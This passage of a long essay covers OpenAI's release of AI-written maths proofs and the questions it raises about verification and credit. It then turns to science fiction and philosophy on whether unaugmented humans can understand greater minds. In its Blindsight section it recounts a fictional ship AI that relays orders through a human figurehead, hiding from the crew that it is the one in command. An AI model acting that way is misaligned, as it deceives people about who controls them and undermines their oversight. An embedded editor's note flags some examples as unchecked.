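Nobody had fully checked the collection when it came out. Fewer than half of the proofs came with a version in Lean that a program can check, though sources give different figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, gives about 42 percent of the main results. Some of the difference may come from code that OpenAI added later.

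Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper. Two others depended on that paper, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not many, but papers that nobody has read closely may contain errors that haven't been found. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

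### Correct, but about what?

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution, with accompanying Lean code, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the code with OpenAI's paper and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

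Mathematicians who read the paper to understand the verified proof were therefore reading about something else. The translations in Chiang's story have a similar problem, but here people found the mismatch by comparing the two versions. The story's interpreters can't do that because they have no access to the original.

Another case took more than a month. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, on which much of particle physics rests, has a sound mathematical foundation. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private while they checked it, then released it in late November with their assessments. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, criticized the assessments in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He says they mainly check that the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language, and that those for some related material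 are "highly incomplete". He calls the affair a publicity stunt and sees few new ideas in the manuscript. Woit is a harsh critic of OpenAI, but even a generous reader would agree that the five experts spent weeks mostly working out what the proof meant.

Many of the October manuscripts are also badly written. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those solved. He couldn't understand the paper, and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". She asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". The result may still be right, but people can't yet count on one AI to explain another's work. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University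 of Chile, was more positive, telling *Scientific American* that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

Clear writing may not be enough either. In July 2026, AI produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions that turn several numbers into the same quantity of new numbers using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can always undo the first one. To refute it, someone needs a function with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output, because no function can turn that one output back into both inputs.

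The counterexample is three lines long, and anyone who knows the algebra can check it. *Mathematics and AI* (2026), a page from the University of Oxford, uses it as a key example of an AI solution that settles a major question without adding any understanding. People can see that the function works, but they still want to know why it works when so many others don't. That leaves interpreters plenty to do, and a result this short is easier to start from than one that runs to a thousand pages.

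### Is there really no competition?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared the October release to something very like bronze and steel. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes his image of a hunter-gatherer who has spent his life learning to survive in the rainforest, until a resort hotel with a helipad and heated pools springs up next door. (The Week credits only "one computer scientist", but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* names Aaronson.)

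Mathematicians can't carry on as before, the way Chiang's editor would say the hunter-gatherer can, because they earn jobs and reputations by being the first to solve open problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the release had wiped out the research programs of many early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Some researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers so that AI companies won't collect them. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas.

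Secrecy would also make interpretation harder, because mathematicians work out what a proof means partly by talking about it. An economy of abundance would make losing a job matter less, but people could still mind losing a problem they had worked on for forty years.

Some mathematicians objected to the release in terms close to Herche and Kern's. The Association for Human Mathematics said that publishing over 700 files at once demonstrated power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. According to Woit's *Slopocalypse*, an advisory group of nine mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on their private models. OpenAI went ahead, saying it had drawn on the group's advice about how to publish. It has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the results. Mathematicians therefore had some influence over how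 the company published the results, but almost none over whether it produced them.

### What Gowers and Barak propose

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Timothy Gowers had suggested in July that mathematicians should change what they give credit for. If one person gets an AI to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works to digest the solution and explain it to others, Gowers thinks most of the credit should go to the second person. This credit would be less like admiration for talent and more like the gratitude people feel toward the author of a beautiful textbook. He imagines future mathematicians choosing from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and writing books about what they find.

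This is almost exactly the editor's hermeneutics, but Gowers has a better argument for it. He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but hardly anyone would know how to use them, so reviving mathematics would take decades. AI could have the same effect more slowly if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. The literature would be much larger than today's, but no community would understand it. Interpreters would prevent this even if they never found a new application.

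Gowers then asks why an AI couldn't do this job too. A later version of ChatGPT might talk with a reader about their tastes and background, then write the ideal textbook for them. He expects people to stay better at such work only "for a little while yet". In Chiang's story, interpreters keep their work because the metahumans translate badly. An AI that explained itself well would help readers, who would then have less need for interpreters.

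Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *Math after AI*, he points out that proving new theorems has not always been what mathematicians valued most. Euclid is famous largely for organizing results that others had found. Barak expects teaching to matter as much as ever, partly because he wants people to stay in control of their future, which an educated society will be better able to do. He would also keep human curiosity in science, since nobody can predict which questions will prove useful. In 1940, G. H. Hardy wrote that no one had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. Number theory now protects secret messages, and satellite navigation corrects for relativity.

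Barak also thinks people will be able to keep understanding what AI discovers, because they have always dealt with complexity by inventing better abstractions. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took brilliant people many years to develop. He accepts that readers may not follow every step of a proof, just as nobody today checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly.

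That comparison is reassuring because people know what multiplication is and could do it themselves with enough paper, but Chiang's scientists constantly have to skip steps they could never follow. The evidence so far favors Barak, at least for some proofs, since mathematicians have already understood and built on a GPT model's refutation of Erdős's conjecture about distances.

<!-- Note to editor: the copy of Chiang's story (S3) was flagged as awaiting your decision, so this section does not draw on it or cite it. The account of the story rests on your brief, Herche and Kern, 4 gravitons and earlier sections. It therefore lacks the story's own examples of the three kinds of hermeneutics and its details of the parents' choice; these can go in if you clear the source. No supplied page covered "Understand"; that passage, and the Linear B, Antikythera, eflornithine and gluon examples, come from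 general knowledge and need checking. -->

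## Is there a limit to what an unaugmented mind can understand?

The scientists in Chiang's story may never understand metahuman work, however long they study it. Vinge also thought that some minds would be beyond ordinary people at any speed. Egan disagrees, and thinks a human could understand anything a greater mind had to say, given enough time. If he is right, augmentation mostly saves time, and people who refuse it will learn the same things later than others. If Vinge and Chiang are right, those people will never learn some of them.

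### Egan's notebook

In a 2009 *Aurealis* interview with Egan, the philosopher Russell Blackford brought up Freud's list of blows to human pride. Copernicus had moved people from the center of the universe, Darwin had shown that they were animals, and Freud claimed to have shown that they didn't control their own minds. Egan called Freud "an appalling pseudo-scientist" but agreed that minds arise from natural processes like everything else. He also thought these demotions had a limit. By mastering abstract reasoning, he said, humans had already crossed a threshold that put them on an equal footing with any other being that could do the same.

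His argument depends on an idea from computing called Turing completeness. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple machine that works on a strip of paper divided into squares. It reads one square at a time and follows a table of rules. Three rules are enough to add one to a number in binary, starting from the right-hand digit:

- If the square contains 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
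- If the square contains 0, write 1 and stop.
- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

These rules turn 1011, which is eleven, into 1100, which is twelve. Other tables can multiply numbers or play chess. Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of any other if someone writes the other machine's table on its strip of paper. It looks up each rule in the table and carries it out. A computer is Turing complete if it can do everything this universal machine can. Such a computer can perform any calculation that any other computer can, although it may take much longer and need much more storage.

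Egan's example was his 1988 Amiga 500. He said that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, it could do anything his 2008 iMac could except respond to outside events in real time. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so he would have needed about 1,200 of them to replace one gigabyte of memory.

He suspected that something similar was true of minds. His argument goes roughly like this:

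1. A computer with a few basic operations can perform any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and storage.
2. All minds capable of abstract reasoning likewise share the same basic tools.
3. Greater minds may think faster and know more facts, but they have no basic tool that humans lack.
4. A human with enough time and storage could therefore understand whatever a greater mind had to say.

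Even with aliens whose culture was a billion years old, Egan thought people would need only "enough patience, and a very large notebook".

Turing proved the claim about computers, at least for machines with unlimited storage. The claim about minds is a guess, and Egan presented it as one. His argument needs the notebook because no brain has unlimited storage. Clark and Chalmers might say that a person who relied on such a notebook had already extended their mind, but paper is a very mild augmentation that doesn't require altering the brain.

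### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that human brains might be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory.

Deutsch thinks Rees could mean one of two things. Human brains may be too slow or have too little memory, in which case computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Or humans may lack something that no amount of automation could supply. Deutsch says the second view implies that the world can't be explained, and that people who accept it might as well have kept their belief in Persephone, the Greek goddess whose myth explained the seasons.

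Quantum theory explains a great deal even though chimpanzees can't understand it, so there could also be explanations that humans can't understand. David Deutsch replies that chimpanzees don't explain anything at all, whereas humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He expects any real AI to be a universal explainer too, able to understand the same things as a human.

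In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked why AI would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch replied that the brain's hardware limits people only in speed and memory, and that people could increase both with the same technology they used to build a faster machine. If some part of the brain were needed for mathematical insight, an artificial device could send the same signals to a person who lacked that part. This is much more encouraging for people willing to add the device than for those who remain unaugmented.

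Patel also asked about the more than one in five American adults who can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Could they have invented the theory of quantum computing? Deutsch said that in principle they could, because what they lacked was knowledge and the desire to acquire it. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, which suggests that people differ in hardware as well. Deutsch replied that the twins might share some trait that makes adults treat them alike without noticing. He couldn't say what the trait was, so this is a weak answer. But the twin evidence doesn't refute him either, because IQ tests measure how well people do in an hour or two, and Deutsch's claim is about what they could understand eventually.

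He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes in a limit. He told Patel that to say something is impossible, you need an explanation of why. Mathematicians have given such explanations in some cases by proving that no computation can settle certain questions. But those proofs apply to every computer, so they limit greater minds as well as ours.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* gives a reason to expect a limit: natural selection designed humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. So nobody should take unlimited understanding for granted, but the argument doesn't show where understanding stops, since humans also understand prime numbers, which didn't help their ancestors reproduce either.

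The article's better example is quantum mechanics. Physicists accept it because it predicts experiments extremely well, but they still disagree about what it means. Deutsch finds it perfectly clear under the interpretation that a particle takes every possible path, each in a different universe, but few other physicists are convinced. Egan was more cautious in the 1998 *Gigamesh* interview, saying that parts of the theory were only "a recipe for making predictions", and that people might or might not have a definite answer about the rest in twenty years. They still don't have one. This could be a sign that unaugmented minds have a limit, but it could also mean that nobody has had the right idea yet.

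### Minds that differ in kind

Vinge argues for a limit with the example of a dog that thinks like a dog for a thousand years and gains no human insight. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to merge, copy parts of themselves, and communicate much faster than speech or writing allows. Chiang's metahumans similarly share their findings by digital neural transfer.

Even if metahumans communicate in a new way, other people may still be able to understand their results. A colorblind botanist can't see that a tomato is red, but she can measure the light it reflects, predict when other people will call it ripe, and understand ripening. Similarly, metahumans could have experiences nobody else can have and still produce science that others can learn.

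A reader commenting on Blackford's *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), a blog post that quotes the notebook argument, cites the philosopher Donald Davidson in support of Egan. Davidson argued that if we couldn't translate any of what a creature said, we would have no reason to think it was speaking a language. That is a problem for anyone who imagines a mind whose every thought is beyond us. Chiang's story doesn't depend on such a mind, since people can still learn some things from the metahumans.

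An essay from the Foresight Institute supports Egan's view. It describes a hypothetical brain made of 100,000 first-rate human minds, all running 100 times faster than ours. According to the essay, this "hyperhuman intellect" wouldn't understand anything that those humans couldn't have understood in enough centuries. But it would do ten million years' worth of human thinking every year, so one person working alone couldn't keep up.

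Egan dislikes the idea of minds that differ in kind. He told the magazine *Albedo One* that he hated the word "transhuman" because it suggested that people would turn into something alien and incomprehensible. He preferred to stress what humans of different eras have in common. But his preference isn't evidence about whether such minds could exist. The gap between dogs and people, which Vinge cites, shows that minds have differed in kind at least once, but not whether this could happen again above the human level.

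### Following steps without understanding them

A person can follow instructions perfectly without knowing what they are for. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering notes written in Chinese. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man has no idea what the notes say. Some philosophers would say that the man and his rulebook together understand Chinese, but the man himself still doesn't. Someone who worked through a greater mind's program by hand might be in the same position.

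In the discussion of Deutsch, one participant thinks he could have learned the rules of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea why he was using them. If he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again, and he might not have noticed it was missing.

Working through a greater mind's thinking by hand would also take far too long. If that mind performs a thousand trillion steps a second and a person performs one, the person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of its thought.

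Egan's best reply is that nobody would have to do this. He said people could come to grips with whatever the aliens "had to say", which suggests that the aliens would explain things and people would study the explanations, which could be very long. He told Blackford that advanced science mostly consists of fairly simple operations on unfamiliar ideas, and that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics used in general relativity. He also knows that having a proof isn't the same as understanding it, which is why his character Yatima refuses to copy the Truth Mines.

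This answers Searle as long as the aliens' ideas come in pieces that a human can learn one at a time. Turing's proof doesn't guarantee that they do. It shows that a long calculation can always be broken into simple steps, but a person might understand each step without understanding the whole.

### How much a person can hold in mind

Another reader of Blackford's post objected that understanding something complex means modeling many parts of it at once, which takes enough working memory. Psychologists often put the limit of working memory, which holds what people are thinking about, at around four items. Four items have six pairwise relations, while twenty have 190. Somebody could write all 190 in Egan's notebook and still be unable to think about them together.

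The best reply is that people learn to treat many things as one. A chess master sees a few familiar groups of pieces where a beginner sees twenty separate ones. Similarly, once Yatima understands curvature, ve can use the idea without thinking about every triangle. A student with the same working memory as a medieval scholar can therefore think about things the scholar couldn't.

Grouping works when the groups can stand in for the details, which may not always be possible. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no neighboring regions match. They used a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements. A person can check any one of these, but many mathematicians felt that they still didn't understand why four colors are enough. A mind that could hold all the cases at once might see a reason that we can't. It might also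 find that there isn't one, and so have no deeper understanding to share.

Limited working memory is the most serious objection to Egan, because it is the kind of explanation Deutsch asks for. It still isn't proof, because nobody can show that an unaugmented human will never understand a particular idea. Someone may later find a simpler way to express it.

### Earthworms and cats

A third reader of the post objected that Egan's argument implies earthworms should be able to understand us, since they have neurons too. If they can't because our brains are so much more complex, then aliens with more complex brains than ours could have thoughts that we can't grasp.

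Egan can reply that Turing completeness takes more than neurons. A box of transistors isn't a computer until someone connects them in the right way, and a pocket calculator that only adds and subtracts can't run a chess program however long it has. Turing completeness requires abilities that include following a new set of rules and using stored results to decide what to do next. Humans can do this with pencil and paper, but earthworms can't follow a new set of rules.

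Cleverer animals are a harder test. Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. He thought this looked like forming a theory and testing it. Deutsch credited the cat's genes, which contain a program sophisticated enough to deal with branches and therefore with door handles. He added that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no idea of making things worse briefly to get out. He says in Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?* that such knowledge can only be about things that affected whether a gene spread, so a cat can know about branches but not quasars.

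Egan's threshold is a good answer for earthworms, and perhaps for cats, but it is less reassuring about differences between minds above it. The boy in kindergarten could already follow logical rules, which put him above the threshold, yet he was still far from understanding semiconductor physics. He closed that gap by growing up as well as by studying. An adult trying to understand a greater mind can still study, but their own mind may have finished developing.

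### Twenty-eight years of reading

Even if an ordinary person could understand any given idea, they would die before understanding all of them. One of Blackford's readers remarked that it doesn't help him much to know that he could follow all the thoughts of the physicist Edward Witten given unlimited time, since his own time is limited.

A mathematician who spent two weeks on each of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts would need 1,444 weeks, or about 28 years, to get through them. That could be most of her career, and any new publications would add to the time. One of Egan's citizens, thinking a thousand times as fast, would finish in ten days.

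New results will keep arriving, though. Let *r* be the number that arrive each year and *c* the number she can read. Starting with *B* unread manuscripts, after *t* years she will have

unread manuscripts = *B* + (*r* − *c*)*t*

If she takes two weeks to read each manuscript, she reads 26 a year (*c*). If 722 new ones arrive every year (*r*), the pile grows by 696 a year. After ten years she will have read 260 and have 6,960 more waiting than when she started. The pile keeps growing as long as *r* is larger than *c*, even if no manuscript is too hard for her, so a mind with no limit on what it can understand can still fall behind.

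Egan could reply that she doesn't have to read alone. Twenty-eight mathematicians could keep up with 722 manuscripts a year, although each would read only about a twenty-eighth of them. If the number of manuscripts doubled every year, they would need 56 readers the next year and more than 28,000 after ten years. They could also skip the dull results, but someone would still have to look at each result to decide whether it was dull.

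People may also get faster at understanding results. Calculus was new to the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century, and teenagers now learn it at school. If better explanations cut the reading time from two weeks to half a day, one person could read 722 results a year. Whether people can keep up therefore depends on how quickly results arrive and how quickly people simplify them, and Turing's work doesn't show which will be faster.

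Colleagues can't help if a single idea takes longer than a lifetime to learn. They can divide up a pile of manuscripts, but each person who wants to understand the idea has to learn all of it. Egan's citizens don't have this problem because they don't age.

His exception for events in real time also matters more than he suggests, because people may eventually understand greater minds through patience without necessarily having a say in what those minds do. Suppose a government has a month to decide whether to allow a new drug, and its scientists need six years to understand how the drug works. They may eventually understand it perfectly, but the government will have made its decision without them.

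### Writing about a greater mind

Arguments about computers and earthworms don't settle the question, and the stories are weak evidence because unaugmented people wrote them. Vinge noticed that writers who tried to predict technology carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". It had once seemed safe to place unknowable minds in space empires millions of years away, but now even stories set among the planets of our own solar system seemed to need them.

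Vinge had learned this from "Bookworm, Run!" and from John W. Campbell's rejection of his next attempt. In the recollection quoted in *Vinge's Law*, he says that straightforward extrapolation had left him "precipitated over an abyss", and that the best a writer can do is creep up to the edge. Campbell's advice left out an option that amused Vinge, writing about a superman who has gone senile. Vinge later found another solution in his Zones of Thought novels, where the greatest possible intelligence, even for an AI, falls as characters get closer to the center of the galaxy. He told Strange Horizons that readers can often spot the device an author has added to keep superhuman minds away so that the story can still be about "human-size characters".

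The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned Vinge's experience into a rule that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. The reason is easiest to see in chess, where anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play just as well by making those moves.

Yudkowsky also lists three ways to cheat a little. An author can plant what a character will need in earlier chapters, choose puzzles the character can solve, or declare that a good idea works. Stross uses the last of these in *Accelerando* when he declares that Manfred Macx's inventions make people rich. Egan chose a puzzle Yatima could solve, one that human mathematicians had solved long before he wrote the novel. The science fiction writer Larry Niven adds that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, which makes a fast mind easier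 to write than a mind with better ideas.

Egan admits that he works within this limit. The characters in his novel *Incandescence* (2008) can take skills and whole bodies of knowledge from a vast library whenever they want, but he told Blackford that "from moment to moment" they are just thinking the way people think now.

*Diaspora* is poor evidence that patience is enough, because Egan could only give his citizens ideas that he could understand or at least describe. Their science would seem within reach of a patient human whether or not real minds have a limit. Chiang's story is equally poor evidence that a limit exists, because he could tell readers that metahuman science is baffling but couldn't show them any of it. Egan gave a similar warning about prediction, saying that even the most scrupulous science fiction writers make choices that let them tell the story they want to tell. He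 thought many enthusiasts for uploading had forgotten this.

The limit matters less in *Rainbows End*, where Robert Gu watches his son talk to somebody Robert can't see. Vinge could write this scene without having met a superintelligence because he had probably been the only person in a room who couldn't follow the conversation.

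## Can intermediate minds carry understanding between humans and posthumans?

If a person can't follow a greater mind, somebody in between might be able to explain it to them. In *Diaspora*, the bridgers of Atlanta have organized a society around this idea. They are fleshers who alter themselves by degrees, so that people whose minds are too different to communicate directly can reach each other through a chain of intermediaries.

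### The bridgers of Atlanta

Yatima and Inoshiro meet the bridgers when they visit the city in abandoned robot bodies. A bridger named Liana tells them what has gone wrong among the fleshers, in a speech that Sharpen Your Axe's *Culture War Bridgers* reprints at length. Many exuberants started with practical changes, such as a new digestive system or reflexes for living in the ocean. Others went on to change language, perception and thought. Some now understand genetics or the weather as intuitively as a static understands a rock.

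These groups divide the world into different categories and care about very different things, and some can barely understand one another even with translation software. Suppose one exuberant can feel an approaching storm as directly as other people feel the edge of a table. She may never have needed to explain the feeling. A neighbor with a weaker version of this sense would know what she means, and might also know enough ordinary meteorology to describe it to somebody without it.

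Liana says the founders came from Turin three centuries earlier, planning to produce neighbors like this for everyone. They began with the ancestral brain and made small changes in each generation, but never the same ones for everybody. Bridger children therefore differ from their parents and, increasingly, from one another. Each bridger can easily talk to a circle of people, and every circle overlaps with others.

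A simplified version shows why the spread matters. Suppose minds differ in only one way, so everyone has a position on a scale from 0 to 100 and can talk to anyone within 20 points. A person at 0 can't talk to a person at 100, but people at 20, 40, 60 and 80 can pass messages between them. Four intermediaries is also the most that any two bridgers need. If half the population moved to 0 and the other half to 100, no chain could connect them, however many people there were. Liana thinks this happens when a whole population alters itself in the same direction.

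Reaching exuberants who live elsewhere is harder. Another bridger warns the visitors that a chain to the most remote groups takes time to set up and is "not a party trick we can turn on at a moment's notice."

### A warning that few believed

Twenty-one years later, Yatima and Inoshiro return to warn that the gamma-ray burst is coming, after an observatory on the Moon picked up gravitational waves that revealed it. Kirkus Reviews names Liana and her partner, Orlando, as the fleshers Yatima warns. Egan writes in his synopsis that the visitors "meet suspicion and disbelief", and that the warning saves some lives.

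The fleshers can act on this without understanding neutron stars, as long as they believe that something deadly is coming and that they should take shelter or upload. But they have good reasons for doubt. The citizens hadn't expected the neutron stars to collide for millions of years, so the visitors are asking people to rely on science that has just proved badly wrong. Few fleshers could check the measurements themselves.

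Uploading is the best escape available, but it also looks suspicious to the fleshers. In a 2018 discussion on the Orion's Arm forum, one reader notes that fleshers object to uploading on principle because they descend from people who refused it centuries earlier. Most still refuse it when the burst comes. Another reader recalls that fleshers and polises had separated their communication networks because of past abuses on both sides. A flesher might easily conclude that the citizens had invented a catastrophe to turn everybody into software.

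Atlanta's chains were little help with this, because they connected fleshers to other fleshers, and nobody in the city was partway between a flesher and a citizen. Some people who wouldn't believe a stranger in a robot's body might still have believed a neighbor, so it made sense to start with the bridgers. But each person would then have had to convince the next, and the most distant groups took longest to reach.

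### Orlando's copies

The storm after the burst leaves Orlando fatally injured. According to Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, Yatima uploads him with a nanotechnological device called an Introdus, which destroys his body as it scans it. He becomes one of the few people in the polis who know from experience how bridging works.

Much later, he uses the method to talk to an alien mind. A reader on the Orion's Arm forum explains that Orlando copies himself, giving each copy a slightly different mind, until the chain can pass messages to the alien. Because he is software, he can do this without waiting for children to grow up. His first copy also shares his memories, so the two can understand each other almost perfectly.

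Choosing the changes must be harder than it was in Atlanta, though. The bridgers worked between groups with common ancestors, whereas Orlando has to find changes that bring a copy closer to a mind unrelated to humans. Citizens usually can't predict what an untried change will do without running the altered mind. Presumably he has to test whether each new copy understands the alien better than the last one did, and whether the last one can still talk to it.

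If the chain works, Orlando doesn't have to think like the alien. A nearly identical copy of him tells him what the alien has communicated, and he can ask that copy questions. The copy can pass on any question he can't answer to the next copy in the chain. Orlando could learn a lot this way, but everything he learns has been retold several times, and only the copy at the far end deals with the alien's thoughts in anything like their original form.

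The copies are also people, and they still exist after the conversation ends. The copy nearest the alien has changed the most, so merging again seems least likely to suit him. Whether he still counts as Orlando is a separate question. He might prefer to stay as he is, but he would then depend on his neighbors for company. If one of the copies in the middle left, those on either side could lose their only way of talking to each other.

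### Explaining the incomprehensible

Orlando's copies need to understand what they pass on. Peter Watts, in *Blindsight* (2006), imagines an intermediary who doesn't.

Siri Keeton, the novel's narrator, works as a synthesist in 2082. People have altered brains and built machines whose analysis they can't follow and whose answers they can't verify. They can take the answers on faith or hire someone like Siri to simplify them. He compares this to squashing a four-dimensional shape into two dimensions and praying that nothing important breaks. Specialists complain that he mangles their work for powerful people who know nothing. Siri's clients have no equivalent of Lean, which can check an AI's proof for mathematicians who can't follow it.

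When Siri was eight, surgeons removed half his brain to stop his epilepsy. He got through childhood by observing people, working out the rules they followed and imitating their behavior. He treats specialists' work in much the same way. He thinks information has a shape that he can change correctly without knowing what the information means. Network Ecologies' *On Peter Watts' Blindsight* compares him to the man in Searle's Chinese room.

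Chelsea, whom Siri later dates, describes his job as "Explaining the Incomprehensible to the Indifferent" and asks how he understands these people himself. He says it helps that he finds nearly everyone else incomprehensible too, which she takes as a joke.

The government then sends Siri far beyond the planets with a crew of enhanced specialists to report on a possible alien presence. The biologist can hear X-rays, and the linguist shares her brain with several other personalities. *When Speech Is an Assault* (2019) points out that the crew members mix languages so that no single one limits their thinking. Their implants can supply subtitles. Siri puts it all into terms his audience can follow, so the novel's readers depend on him as much as the people on Earth do.

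This works until Siri meets something his rules don't cover. He can't read Robert Cunningham, the replacement biologist, who has connected himself to a lot of laboratory equipment. Network Ecologies explains that Siri looked for reactions in Cunningham's body, when many of them were in his machines. Siri had only the patterns to go on, but somebody who understood Cunningham's work might have noticed that the reports were missing something.

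By the end of *Blindsight*, Siri is alone in a shuttle with the ship's final records. He can compress and rearrange them into a form that an ally might be able to use, but he says he doesn't know what any of it means.

### Messages and understanding

Siri can pass on a message, which may be all that people need in an emergency. But a messenger who has only memorized a message, without understanding it, can't answer questions that the sender didn't anticipate. Suppose a messenger tells a farmer in Atlanta to stay underground during the burst, and she asks whether she can plant crops afterwards. If the messenger understands that gamma rays can destroy the ozone layer, and that more ultraviolet light will then reach the ground, he or she could tell her that her crops will be in danger for years.

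A chain of people who understand their neighbors can deal with questions like hers, but it can't increase the mental capacity of the person at the end. If an idea takes more working memory than that person has, the intermediaries have to find a simpler way to explain it or leave something out. If Chiang's scientists ever developed the therapy their editor hopes for, which would raise intelligence gradually, listeners could move up the chain themselves.

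Atlanta is therefore a better model for some gaps than for others. The exuberants Liana describes differ mostly in what they notice and care about, and a good intermediary can explain an unfamiliar concern to someone capable of sharing it. But an ordinary person and one of Chiang's metahumans may differ mainly in how much they can understand, and adding more intermediaries would not necessarily help with that.

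### How much a chain loses

Even good intermediaries make mistakes, and these add up. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each link in a chain keeps 95 percent of the sense of what it receives. After *n* links,

share of the sense kept = 0.95ⁿ

Two bridgers with four people between them are five links apart. If each link keeps about 95 percent of the meaning, a question arrives with about 77 percent of its sense. The answer has to come back through another five links, so the whole exchange crosses ten and keeps about 60 percent.

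Placing the intermediaries closer together helps only if the loss at each link falls faster than the distance. Each intermediary would have less to translate, but the chain would need more of them. If half the distance means half the loss, twenty links that each lose 2.5 percent still keep only about 60 percent of the understanding. If half the distance meant a quarter of the loss, the twenty links would keep about 78 percent.

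Checking understanding at each link is more promising. The listener restates the idea in their own words, and the speaker corrects any mistakes. If this recovers half of what each of the original ten links would have lost, the chain keeps about 78 percent of the meaning. If it recovers four-fifths, the figure rises to about 90 percent. Checking slows every conversation, which would have been a serious drawback with a gamma-ray burst on the way. It also works only when the speaker understands the listener well enough to recognize a mistake. A specialist could correct Siri's summary only if the specialist could still think in simple enough terms to see how the clients would interpret it.

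People can also send an explanation by two routes and compare the results. Bridgers' circles overlap, so many bridgers probably have more than one route. When the explanation concerns the physical world, the recipient can test it. If a recipe for a new alloy passes through ten translators and the metal is as strong as it should be, the important parts of the recipe have probably survived.

Real explanations don't lose meaning in neat percentages. Removing "not" from "Do not go outside" cuts only one word in four but reverses the instruction. The losses may also be uneven, because the first intermediary might simplify an idea so much that the others have little left to lose. If everyone in the chain shares a wrong assumption, they can check with one another repeatedly without finding it.

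### Living as a link

Intermediaries may have an unpleasant time, since neither side entirely trusts them. Sharpen Your Axe compares them to the Catalan Socialists, who accept parts of the nationalist case without wanting independence. Supporters of independence see the Socialists as traitors, and opponents think they are wishy-washy. But being in the middle also has advantages, as the Socialists are the most popular party in Catalonia.

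The bridgers are the best off of the three groups of intermediaries. They live among people like themselves, and each one who acts as a link for others can also rely on others as links. But parents alter their children to keep the community spread out, and the children, who have no say, might have preferred to be more like everybody else. Orlando at least agrees to his own plan, and each copy presumably starts out knowing why he made it. But he can't ask a copy for consent before it exists, and by the time the last one is different enough to talk to the alien, it may no longer care about his reasons.

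Siri doesn't really have a choice about joining the mission. When his father calls to say it needs a synthesist, Siri realizes the organizers have already had his previous contract canceled. He also knows they could use drugs to make him agree if he refused. His parents chose the operation that made him good at this work, and his father says he would undo whatever made Siri that way if he could.

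The bridgers serve everyone in the chain, since messages can go in both directions, while Siri mainly serves the people who sent him. The specialists suspect this, and the first biologist, Isaac Szpindel, calls him "commissar". Even the people he reports to have little influence over what happens next, because the ship is more than half a light-year away and sending a report and getting a reply would take over a year.

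Siri also depends on an intermediary himself, in a worse arrangement. The crew takes orders from Jukka Sarasti, a vampire from an extinct species that preyed on humans and that scientists revived for its exceptional intelligence. The ship's AI, the Captain, communicates through Sarasti. After one of the ship's robots kills Sarasti, the Captain uses his body to type messages. Siri asks whether Sarasti ever made a decision himself. The Captain replies only that people dislike taking orders from machines and are happier this way.

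If a bridger misrepresented one neighbor to another, someone else in Atlanta could contradict them. The ship's crew could reach the Captain only through Sarasti, so they couldn't find out whose orders he was giving them.

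## Is the mind that keeps pace still the person who began?

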